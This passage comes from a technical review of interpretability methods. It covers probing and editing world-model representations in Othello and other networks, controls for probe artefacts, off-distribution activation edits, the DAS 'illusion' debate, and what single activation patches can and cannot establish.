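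For each pair of games, Chawla and colleagues trained separate linear probes on the same network and compared the probes' directions. They also looked for the rotation that brings the two sets of directions closest together.

| Compared with Classic | Cosine similarity | Similarity after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | about 0.95 | at most slightly higher |
| DelFlank | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
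| Iago | about 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Random control | 0.03 | 0.68 |

The random control matters because a rotation of a 512-dimensional space has 130,816 adjustable parameters and here has to align only 192 pairs of directions. The fitted rotation can therefore bring even unrelated directions to a similarity of 0.68, which would look impressive without the control.

The edits added a probe direction at all eight layers with a strength of 5. Directions from the other game's probe worked nearly as well as those from the matching probe, even for Classic and DelFlank. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the network mostly uses one representation of the board for both games.

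The DelFlank result supports this, because changing a disc's owner affects moves along lines through the disc in Classic but on neighbouring squares in DelFlank. A Classic direction that only raised the scores of moves that would become legal in Classic should therefore fail on DelFlank boards. The Classic direction worked there, which suggests that it represents the disc's owner and that other parts of the network apply the rules.

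However, the test may be too blunt to distinguish one shared direction from two overlapping ones. If the Classic and DelFlank directions have equal length and a cosine of 0.67, a push of strength 5 along the first moves the reading along the second by

5 × 0.67 = 3.35

This equals the shift from a matched edit of strength 3.35. If that is enough to change the predicted moves, both edits will score well. Chawla and colleagues did not fully optimise the strength, and repeating the edit at eight layers makes a saturated score more likely. Weaker edits would be a better test. If the mismatched edit always needed about 1.5 times the strength of the matched one for the same effect, the overlap alone would explain why the mismatched edit works.

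The mismatched edits worked nearly as well as matched ones, even though evidence from NoMidFlip shows that they miss a difference between the boards. Many lists of moves are legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but lead to different positions. If a move traps three discs, for example, the middle one changes colour only in Classic. To predict well, the network must combine the legal moves from both positions, weighted by how likely each game is. The two probes' directions differed most for the squares most likely to differ between the two games. At layer 5, the probability that a square differed explained 35% of the variation in how far apart the directions were, and by the last layer it explained 95%.

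Another intervention supports the same conclusion. Pushing layer 5 towards "this game is NoMidFlip" made the network more likely to choose moves that fit NoMidFlip, but hardly changed how accurately later layers encoded the NoMidFlip board. The two games have the same rule for legal moves, so the network could not have switched to NoMidFlip moves by applying a different rule to a single board. It probably already encoded parts of both boards and began to rely more on the NoMidFlip parts, though the intervention may also have changed the encoding in a way that linear probes miss.

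By contrast, almost no DelFlank game in the training data could be mistaken for Classic after the first dozen moves. On lists of moves that are legal in both games, the DelFlank probe was only about 67% accurate at layer 5, compared with 99% for the Classic probe. Pushing the first layer towards DelFlank raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77%. Here, the network seems to settle on one game early and mostly build that game's board.

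These results fit a largely shared board, with separate information where the games conflict, better than one identical board. A more precise test would use only move sequences that are legal in both games, edit a square on which the games disagree, and check whether the Classic direction affects only the Classic part of the prediction.

Iago required a different test because its directions match Classic's only after a rotation. Chawla and colleagues estimated one rotation of the whole residual stream from some games and applied it to others. The network was given Classic moves, but after the rotation it predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost as well as it normally does. This worked at every layer except the last, where no computation remained to use the rotated activation. The rotation's flexibility is less of a concern here than in the comparison of probe directions, because the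 rotation generalised to new games. Chawla and colleagues note that the result doesn't show whether the network maintains one board or two with the same structure.

### Whether the state comes from the network or the probe

Directions from a probe are only as trustworthy as the probe, which might itself compute the state from a record of the input. The usual check is to repeat the analysis on an untrained network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoder features recovered the board with a score of 0.85 on a trained chess network and 0.01 on an untrained one. Linear probes on the trained network scored 0.98. The autoencoder method therefore does not produce a board by itself.

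But a trained network may preserve a neater record of its input than an untrained one, and a probe could learn to interpret that record. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, devised a control for this possibility. They trained a 350-million-parameter transformer on 500,000 short programs that steer a robot around an 8×8 grid. Each training sample gave five examples of the grid before and after the program ran, then the program itself, but never the states in between. By the end of training, the network wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of examples.

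They then trained probes to read the robot's position, direction and whether it faced an obstacle while the network was writing a program. For the control, they kept the programs and activations but changed the meaning of the commands. In the "flip" version, the commands for turning left and right swapped meanings. In the "adversarial" version, all five commands changed meaning. For example, "turn right" moved the robot forward. They traced each program again under the new meanings and trained a new probe to read the resulting states from the original activations.

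If the activations contained only a list of commands, the new probe should be able to learn the new meanings as easily as the old probe learned the real ones. If the network had computed the robot's real state, the new probe would have to convert that state into another one, which should be harder. Assigning random states would not be a fair comparison, because no consistent meaning of the commands could produce them.

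| Probe | Real meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The scores combine the accuracies for the three facts about the robot's current state. Every probe did best with the real meanings. There was no gap between the real and flipped meanings early in training, when the network wrote very few distinct programs. At one point it wrote only programs with nine commands to pick up a marker. The gap then grew as the network became better at writing correct programs, which is expected if the gap reflects something the network learned.

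The adversarial meanings also make the probe's task harder because the facts it reads change more often. Two of the five real commands only pick up or put down markers, which doesn't affect those facts. Under the adversarial meanings, every command turns the robot or tries to move it. This difference may explain part of the large drop. Flipping left and right avoids this problem but is a less sensitive test, since a probe can often obtain the flipped direction by reflecting the real one.

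Part of the gap in both versions could have another explanation. The network's input shows where the robot should end up under the real meanings, and if the activations record this, it would help a probe predict the real states near the end of a program. Jin and Rinard's result is good evidence that a record of the commands is not the whole explanation, but the activations may contain such a record as well as the robot's state. The experiment also leaves the activations unaltered, so it doesn't show whether the network uses the information it encodes.

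### Complete edits and selective edits

Even when a probe reads a state the network computed, editing that state may change other properties too. Canby and colleagues measured this in sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where BERT has to choose between "locks" and "lock". They edited whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural, and checked whether the representation of "keys" stayed the same. In everyday text, the grammatical numbers of the two nouns are correlated, so a probe for one noun might partly rely on the other. To avoid this, they used balanced data for the probes that evaluated the edits.

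For an edit to a specific new value, completeness is the probability that a separate probe gives to that value. With two possible values, selectivity is

S = 1 − |p_after − p_before| / m

where p is the probability of one value of the other property, and m is the largest change that was possible.

Completeness and selectivity conflict because strengthening an edit after the target property has changed barely raises completeness but continues to disturb other properties. Suppose the probe's logit for "plural subject" is −4 and an edit of strength 8 raises it to +4. Another property has a logit of +4, and its direction has a cosine of −0.3 with the direction of the edit, so the edit lowers its logit to 1.6. Completeness is then 0.98 and selectivity 0.85. Doubling the strength brings completeness almost to 1, but lowers the other property's logit to −0.8 and selectivity to 0.32.

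Canby and colleagues found this pattern in real edits. These are the last-layer scores for one method of each type, at the strength with the best combined reliability.

| Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, to a new value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Gradient, to a new value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Linear, removing the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

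The linear Othello edit was the most reliable in the last three layers, while gradient edits did better in the first nine. This is a reason to check both kinds of edit at each layer, though it doesn't show which would be more selective.

The gradient edits had their greatest effect on BERT's choice of verb at strengths above the one where they were most reliable. At these higher strengths, the edits were almost complete but much less selective. A researcher who chooses the strength with the largest effect on the output may therefore choose an edit that also changes more of the other property.

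Canby and colleagues average selectivity over all the other properties, which could hide a serious error on a game board. If an edit to one Othello square completely changed one neighbour and left the other 62 squares alone, its selectivity would be 62/63, or 0.98. The score for the worst-affected square would show this kind of spillover, which Baldwin found between A1 and B2.

### Which control excludes which explanation

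| Control | Explanation it can exclude | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | The original output already fits the edited state | Any disturbance would improve the score |
| Random direction | Any push of that size would work | Any direction in which activations normally vary would work |
| Direction fitted to scrambled labels | The fitting procedure finds influential directions whatever the labels | A related concept would work as well |
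| Placebo concept | That particular related concept has an equal or larger effect | Another related concept is responsible |
| Probe on the raw input | The state is already easy to read from the input | The network encodes the state but does not use it |
| Untrained network | The architecture and the probe are enough to recover the state | The probe interprets a record that training made easier to read |
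| Altered meanings | The probe computes the state from a record of the commands alone | The network encodes the state but does not use it |
| Probe from a game with different rules | The direction only raises the scores of moves that are legal in one game | The games have separate but overlapping representations |
| Fresh probes for other properties | The edit works by changing one of those properties | The edit changes something nobody measured |

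The more specific a study's prediction is, the less it needs these controls. In the pin study, any strong enough push on the value estimate could change the bucket, so the placebo is essential. An Othello edit has to produce a different set of legal moves for each board, and a direction fitted to scrambled labels would be very unlikely to do that a thousand times. The Othello edits still need checks for spillover. They also need checks for the concept's exact form, because they worked even with the wrong labels, "black" and "white".

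## Edits that push activations off their natural distribution

A control direction shows whether other edits of the same size have the same effect. It doesn't show whether the network produced the effect in its normal way, because the edit and the control may both create activations that no real input produces. Such activations can switch on a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on real inputs. If that pathway pushes the output in the predicted direction, the experiment looks like a success but doesn't show how the network processes real inputs.

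### Mixing two natural activations

Even a patch made entirely of natural values can leave the natural distribution. Grant and colleagues prove this for activations that consist of two numbers. Suppose the natural activations for one class of inputs fill a disc with centre c and radius r. A patch takes the first number from the source and the second from the base. If the source is c + (r, 0) and the base is c + (0, r), the patched activation is

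c + (r, r)

and its distance from the centre is √(r² + r²) = r√2. That is 41% further out than any natural activation.

They also prove more generally that swapping coordinates is certain to keep activations within the natural set only if that set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. So if some combination of values never occurs naturally, some patch will produce it. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. DAS rotates the activations before swapping, but the same argument applies to the rotated coordinates.

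Tests of world models can't avoid this entirely, because the causal clause in the definition calls for activations that no real game produces.

Grant and colleagues tested how common the problem is in practice by measuring it for three methods in language models. One adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation, another replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and the third is Boundless DAS, which also learns how many coordinates to swap. They used the earth mover's distance, roughly the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to match the other set. With all three methods, the altered activations were further from the original ones than the natural activations they were supposed to reproduce. The researchers stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods. The measurement shows that the activations differ, but not whether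 the difference matters.

### A unit that only the edit switches on

A small network from the same study shows how the difference can matter. An activation has four numbers, h₁ to h₄, which feed three hidden units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network adds up the three units and outputs "class A" if the total is above zero. Each class has two natural activations. The edit adds the average class-A activation minus the average class-B activation, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

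| Activation | h₁ to h₄ | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, edited | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, edited | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer to A, as predicted. In case 1, the change comes entirely from u₃, which is zero for all four natural activations. In case 2, it comes from u₁, which the network also uses to recognise one of the natural class-A activations. Even case 2 is not quite normal, because u₁ would be zero without the h₄ value of 0.5 left over from class B.

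Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the edited activation onto the convex hull of class A, the set of all weighted averages of natural class-A activations. Here the hull is the line of points (t, 1 − t, 1, 0) with t between 0 and 1. Both edited activations project to its midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are zero and the answer returns to B. The researchers take this to confirm that the divergence caused the original effect.

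This inference isn't justified, because the midpoint is the average class-A activation, and it is the only point on the line that the network doesn't classify as A. An edit that moved an activation exactly to that average would fail too, so failure after projection doesn't prove that the original effect was spurious. Success after projection would also be weak evidence, since the projection turns any vector into a mixture of class-A activations.

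An edit can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, a context value k influences a third possible answer, C. The scores are

A: u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

B: 0.25

C: u₃ + k − 1

and A wins ties with B. On natural activations u₃ is zero, so C can win only if k is above 1.25. After the case 1 edit, u₃ is 0.5 and C wins as soon as k is above 0.75. A researcher who tests the edit only at k = 0 will see the expected answer, A, and miss this change. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing edits in different contexts, though they acknowledge that nobody can test all of them.

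### Turning on a dormant direction

The edit in that example affected the hidden unit by accident. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a method that searches for influential directions can find a hidden pathway that researchers could mistake for a feature the network uses.

Their argument works in two dimensions. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 for one kind of input and −1 for another, but the rest of the network ignores it. The second number would affect the output, but it is 0 on every real input. The first direction is disconnected and the second is dormant. Now patch along v = (1, 1)/√2, with (1, 0) as the source and (−1, 0) as the base. The two activations have projections of 1/√2 and −1/√2 on v, which differ by √2, so the patched activation is

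(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The patch turns a difference in the first number into a change in the second. Patching in the opposite direction gives (0, −1), so the output now depends on which input supplied the activation. Patching either number alone, or both together, would have no effect, because the network ignores the first and the second is 0 for every input. Someone who patched only v would wrongly conclude that it carries the information the network uses.

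Transformer feed-forward layers provide good conditions for this. In GPT-2 Small, each layer computes 3,072 hidden values, and a matrix W_out turns them into the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. The null space of W_out, the set of directions it maps to zero, therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions. These directions may still encode facts about the input, because the layer reads from a residual stream that contains many such facts. Other directions could write almost anything to the residual stream but may never do so on a given task.

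Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in the names task that Zhang and Nanda also used. In each sentence, two people such as Mary and John go somewhere together, John gives something away, and GPT-2 Small must name Mary as the recipient. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward part of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but earlier work had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in its hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The middle column of the table shows how much of the correct name's lead in logits the patch removed. A value above 100% means that the repeated name was ahead on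 average after the patch.

| What they patched | Lead removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in it | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part the main copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

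Patching the whole feed-forward activation slightly increased the right name's lead, but patching a single direction within it cut the lead by almost half. Removing the direction's null-space part, which has no effect by itself, eliminated most of this effect. The direction in the residual stream passed the corresponding test. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the test sentences used new names and a new template.

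The most informative test used a layer with random weights. The researchers trained DAS on this layer's hidden activations, patched them, and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. DAS found a direction with an even larger effect than the original one. Random weights can't have learned anything about names, so the direction's success must depend mainly on the layer's position in the network and on the search itself.

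Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappeared without the null-space part. This helps explain an earlier finding that ROME, a method that changes a fact with a small edit to W_out, succeeds even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. They showed that in layers 20 to 35, ROME's edits are nearly equivalent to an intervention on one direction, which again depends almost entirely on the null space. A successful weight edit is therefore poor evidence of where a network stores a fact.

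Board edits are less prone to this problem because their directions come from probes. DAS adjusts its direction to change the output, so it will use a dormant direction if that helps. A probe is trained only to predict the board from activations. A direction that doesn't vary on real games can't help with that, so a probe's direction would include a useful dormant direction only by chance. The Othello edits also act on the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues consider safer because everything the earlier layers contribute at that token passes through it. But the edit in the ReLU network also used a direction chosen without regard to the output, and it still switched on a hidden unit.

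### The dispute over the "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them helped develop DAS. Their main technical objection is that the null-space test can reject a direction everyone agrees is right.

Their example is a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input x into the hidden values (x, 0, x), multiplies them by the weights (0, 2, 1), and so outputs x. The third value carries the signal, so (0, 0, 1) is the right direction. This direction is the sum of (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the full direction raises the output from 1 to 5. When Wu and colleagues patch with only the first part, the output rises to just 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect, so by this test the right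 direction is also an illusion.

However, that figure depends on leaving the first part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch the whole line along which that part points, which is equivalent to rescaling the part to length one. Rescaling removes the problem here, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the problem worse. The hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5 again.

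This doesn't fix the test, because the illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, then passes as well. The output weights respond to only one direction, so every direction points the same way once its null-space component is removed. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the correct direction keeps. Neither version of the test distinguishes the two directions in this network. The test is more informative in GPT-2 Small, where W_out responds to 768 dimensions, but it needs support from other evidence, such as the result with random weights.

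The other objections concern the experiments on language models. Wu and colleagues regard a direction that switches 4.2% of answers as a failed search, since their own studies have reached about 85%. They also point out that a large percentage change in the logit difference can be trivial. For example, a patch that lowers the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 roughly halves that answer's lead without changing the model's behaviour.

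In the actual task, unlike that example, the correct name starts with an average lead of about 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of the lead lowers the odds to about 6 to 1, a large effect for one direction in one layer when several heads contribute to the task. But the switching rate was low, and searching over 100 dimensions instead of one raised it only to 13%. A researcher who required high interchange intervention accuracy would therefore have rejected the direction. The experiment shows that the mechanism occurs in real models, but not that it explains published DAS results that report high accuracy.

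The factual experiments are weaker evidence against DAS because a separate direction was trained for each pair of facts and tested on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction may represent nothing more general than "give the other prompt's answer", and that it would probably not work for other facts.

The two groups agree on much of the evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the names task, they reached 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the feed-forward activations. They also traced the position signal mainly to the attention heads. The groups disagree about how to describe directions like v. In the two-dimensional example, one can say that (1, 1) and (1, −1) both carry the signal and that their effects cancel out on real inputs. Wu and colleagues would count this as a fact about how the network represents information. Makelov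 and colleagues accept this description as possible but find it implausible, because it would apply to almost any feed-forward layer in a similar place. They concede that their judgement relies on treating layers and heads as meaningful units, since rotating the toy network's hidden values makes the illusory direction the one that carries the signal.

Claims about world models depend mainly on what the network does on real inputs. If two contributions always cancel on those inputs, they don't help the network produce its answers. Patching one of them shows how the network can be made to respond, but it isn't evidence that the network uses the encoded state.

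### When divergence is harmless

An unnatural activation doesn't always make an experiment misleading. Even the right patch in the toy network produces one. Copying the third hidden value from an input x′ gives (x, 0, x′), although the first and third values are equal on every real input. This does no harm because the output ignores the first value. More generally, if a change v lies in the null space of the next weight matrix W, then

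W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

and the rest of the network receives exactly what it would have received without v. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to all the later layers together. A change is harmless to claims about the network's overall behaviour if adding it to any relevant activation leaves the output the same.

Later layers might also use only the sign of a feature. Suppose an Othello network read the owner of E6 from the sign of one number, and the magnitude of that number grew as the game went on. Replacing a large positive value in a late position with a small positive value from an early one would create a combination that never occurs in a game, but the predictions would stay the same.

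Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim that the experiment is meant to support. Grant and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.5h₄

and makes its decision from the sign of y. On real inputs h₁ and h₂ are always equal, so they cancel out and the decision depends on h₃ and h₄. Take (1, 1, 1, 1) as the base, with an output of 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) as the source, with an output of −1. Copying only h₂ gives (1, 3, 1, 1), whose output is −1, exactly that of the source. This supports the claim that changing h₂ can reverse the decision. It would be wrong to conclude that the network normally decides by using h₂. The researchers think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, but the example shows that a simple patch of one coordinate can mislead without any search for a direction.

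A change that leaves the final output the same may still alter an intermediate layer. It could therefore undermine a claim about how layer 6 computes the network's predicted moves without affecting a claim about which moves the network predicts.

### Noise and natural replacements

To see which parts of a network restore an answer, a researcher must first corrupt the prompt. Some patching studies add strong random noise to the embeddings of the important tokens, which gives the network an unnatural input. Others replace those tokens with similar ones, so the corrupted prompt is still a normal input.

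Zhang and Nanda found that this choice affects the conclusions. When they looked for the layers where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the peak effect in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. In some arithmetic tasks, though, replacement gave the sharper peak. Noise also made one attention head in GPT-2 Small appear to hurt performance on the names task, although other evidence shows that the head helps.

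They suspected that noise disrupts the network's normal mechanism as well as removing information. On clean prompts, the attention heads that copy the right name place an average of 0.58 of their attention on it. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", these heads still worked normally, but with the two names' roles reversed. When the researchers used noise instead, the heads split their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other.

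A working mechanism that had lost the information about which name is repeated would also produce an even split, so this result is ambiguous. A second experiment, in which the researchers restored the outputs of the heads that carry the position signal, is more convincing. This recovered the whole logit difference after replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only 0.49 after noise, so the noise must have affected something besides those heads. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, but recommend replacement wherever a suitable token exists.

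Tests of board representations can follow the same advice by taking source activations from other legal positions, as Jenner and colleagues did in chess. But patching between natural inputs can still produce unnatural activations. In the two-dimensional example, both activations came from real inputs, yet the patch activated a dormant direction.

### Detecting and limiting divergence

The simplest check is to measure how far an edited activation lies from natural ones. Grant and colleagues use several measures besides the earth mover's distance, including the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a flat surface fitted through its natural neighbours. But we can't tell from distance which changes matter. In the ReLU network, both edited activations are √0.75, or about 0.87, from the nearest natural activation, but only one switches on the hidden unit.

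Researchers can detect edits that activate normally inactive units by recording which units are active on a large set of real inputs, then checking whether an edit activates any others. This check would miss an edit that uses an unnatural combination of inputs to push a unit over its threshold if that unit is also active on some real inputs. The check is also harder to apply to networks such as GPT-2, whose units have no sharp boundary between on and off.

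Grant and colleagues propose another check, which tests whether the divergence itself changes the output. It projects the edited activation onto the surface fitted through nearby natural activations of the intended class, then adds the part that the projection removes to many natural activations. In the ReLU network, the removed parts are (0, 0, 0, −0.5) for case 1 and (0, 0, 0, 0.5) for case 2. Adding either to the first class-A activation raises its total from 0.25 to 0.5, so the check flags both edits. It can still miss effects that appear only in untested contexts.

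Instead of checking afterwards, one can train the intervention to stay close to natural activations. For this, Grant and colleagues use the counterfactual latent loss. Suppose a swap should produce an activation in which one variable has the source's value and the others keep the base's values. One finds real inputs with exactly this combination and averages their activations to get a target, h_CL. The loss for the patched activation ĥ is

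L = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

where cos is the cosine similarity. Adding a small amount of this loss to Boundless DAS in a language model reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy.

Another experiment, on synthetic activations with ten classes, applied the loss only to the coordinates assigned to the variables. Training on this loss alone gave a divergence of 0.007 along the two relevant dimensions, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS. Accuracy was 99.9% and 99.7%, respectively. So ordinary DAS had moved activations further from the natural ones than the task required, and its accuracy did not reveal this.

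Alignments learned on one group of classes and tested on another did better with the new loss than with ordinary DAS. Across 30 training runs, lower divergence was associated with higher accuracy on the new classes and explained 73% of the variation. But a reduction of 0.025, the size of the one above, would correspond to a gain of less than one percentage point. The runs also used three different training objectives, so some of the correlation may reflect other differences between those objectives.

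A more basic limitation is that the loss needs real inputs with the desired combination of values. Even for the language model, the researchers had to construct extra inputs, and for the unreachable Othello boards no such input exists. Averaging can also cause problems. In the ReLU network, the average of the two class-A activations is the one mixture that the network doesn't classify as class A. The synthetic data avoided this problem because each class formed a single cluster. Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it.

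Several studies from 2026 try to keep edits natural in other ways, such as limiting their size. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares activations from a correct and a shuffled version of a prompt, and scales its edit to the distance between them. It also tests replacing the shuffled activation with the correct one. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) likewise designs edits whose size researchers can compare with the changes that interchange interventions produce. Limiting size helps prevent excessive edits, but an edit of normal size can still push an activation off its natural distribution if it goes in the wrong direction. The patch in the two-dimensional example moves the activation by only √2, while the two natural activations are 2 apart.

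Other studies control the path of the edit. If natural activations lie on a curve, a straight push will usually leave it. For instance, a straight line between two points on a circle passes through the empty interior. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a surface through the natural activations and moves the edited activations along it. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compares the two approaches when steering a language model towards a particular distribution of numbers. Straight pushes took the predictions far from the intended distribution, while moving along a fitted curve kept them much closer.

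Researchers can also learn the shape of the natural set without specifying it beforehand. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) recovers a surface from the data and measures how far outputs stray from plausible ones along the steering path. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model, the kind used to generate images, on a language model's activations. The diffusion model can then guide edited activations back towards natural ones.

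These methods suit quantities that vary smoothly, such as the mean of a distribution. A disc on a board, however, is either black or white, and there may be no natural path between the two. Pulling an edited activation back towards the nearest natural one could also restore the original disc or change its neighbours, so researchers would need to read the whole board again after the correction. For boards that real games can reach, a simpler check is to compare the edited activation, the units it activates and the resulting predictions with those from a game that leads to that board.

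## Rival explanations that pass the same patching tests

Even if every edited activation is natural and every prediction is confirmed, the results may fit several incompatible mechanisms. An experiment rules out a rival explanation only if it includes a case where the two explanations predict different outputs.

In Othello's opening position, for example, there are black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, counting rows from the bottom. Black can't play F5, because the neighbouring disc on E5 is already black and the move would trap nothing. Changing only E5 to white would leave F5 illegal, because there would be no black disc beyond the white ones on E5 and D5. Changing only D5 to black would also leave it illegal, because there would be no white disc in the line to trap. Changing both would make F5 legal, because the white disc on E5 would lie between F5 and the black disc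 on D5.

| Edit | F5 under the rules | F5 if its score ignores the encoded E5 and D5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | illegal | illegal |
| E5 to white | illegal | illegal |
| D5 to black | illegal | illegal |
| Both | legal | illegal |

Editing one disc at a time can't distinguish the real rule from "F5 is never legal here", because F5 stays illegal under both explanations. Both edits could even get perfect top-N scores, since the other moves would change correctly. Ordinary games in which F5 is legal would show that the network can predict the move, but not whether it uses its encoding of these two discs to do so, which only the joint edit tests.

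The experiments that changed many parts of the state at once are therefore more valuable than they look from their numbers. Baldwin's whole-board overwrites, the combined disc edits by Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, and the replacement of all 24 colours on the cube each tested combinations that no series of single edits could test.

### What single patches can miss

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) generalize this point in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* They treat an explanation as a function that predicts the output from the states of a few chosen components. Two explanations are distinguishable exactly when they predict different outputs for at least one state that the experiment reaches. Researchers can therefore work out which explanations an experiment could distinguish before they look at any outputs. Repeating the experiment at the same states reduces noise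 but cannot distinguish explanations that agree on those states.

Suppose component A feeds component B, and one number describes the state of each. Without intervention, A has the value a₀. When someone patches A, B recomputes its value from the new input, and in the simplest case it lands on the line b = ma + c. When someone patches B, A stays at a₀. Single patches therefore reach only two lines, and the interaction

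g = (a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

is zero on both, since each line makes one of the factors zero. Adding any multiple of g to an explanation leaves its predictions for every single patch unchanged.

For example, let b = a and a₀ = 1, and compare the explanation a + b with the rival a + b + 2g.

| Intervention | a | b | a + b | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch A and let B respond | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
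| Patch B | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch A and hold B fixed | 3 | 1 | 4 | −4 |
| Patch both | 3 | 4 | 7 | 11 |

The number of such rivals grows quickly with the number of components. If the output is a cubic polynomial in two components, it has 10 coefficients. Patching one component with different values fixes four combinations of them, and patching the other fixes only three more, because both sets of measurements include the unpatched state. That leaves 3 of 10 dimensions, or 30%, untested. With five components, there are 56 coefficients and single patches fix 16 combinations, so 71.4% of the dimensions remain untested. Testing every combination of four values per component would fix all the coefficients, but for five components this takes 4⁵ = 1,024 states.

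These percentages count dimensions in a space of possible functions, so they don't mean that 71.4% of plausible mechanisms escape detection. They also assume straight-line connections and cubic explanations. If B responds through a normalisation step, the simplest interaction that single patches miss has degree 5, and if it responds through a softmax, no polynomial interaction escapes detection completely.

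Real networks were closer to this second situation. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs, each with a pair of attention layers, in GPT-2 small and two Qwen language models. Single patches always gave some evidence of a cubic interaction, but it was often weak. In 171 runs, the mean square of g was more than ten times as large under joint patching as under single patching, so its typical size was more than three times as large. In 180 runs, this advantage was greater than that of 95% of random directions.

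The figure of 171 out of 185 shows that single patches would usually be a poor way to find such interactions if the networks contained them. It does not show that the networks do contain them. It is also not an estimate of how often the problem occurs in general, because the runs shared prompts and tasks and the researchers chose this analysis after inspecting the data.

### Whether a measured effect carries over

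To measure an interaction directly, let Y(u, v) be the output when A has the replacement value u and B has the replacement value v, and write 0 for a component's original value. Kadu and colleagues calculate

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

If patching B has the same effect whatever the state of A, T is zero. In the F5 example, with 1 for legal and 0 for illegal, T = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The term Y(u, 0) requires holding B at its original value while A changes, which an ordinary patch of A doesn't do.

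They applied the test to the names task in GPT-2 small, where one group of attention heads signals which name is repeated and a later group copies the other name. In the median run, changing an earlier head altered a copying head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size. That figure is an average over the tested states, and the largest change in a run was typically 17.4%. In a replication on 24 new prompts, the results stayed within preset limits for all eight sentence templates. The main limit was 1% of the range of the copying head's effects, or about 6.5% of its typical effect in the first experiment.

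This is good evidence that researchers can reuse the copying head's measured effect when the earlier heads change, at least in this circuit and on average. But the test forces the copying head's output to a chosen value, so it doesn't measure how the earlier heads change what the copying head writes, which is their main role in the published circuit. All of these heads also add their outputs to the same residual stream, so it isn't surprising that their remaining effects nearly add up.

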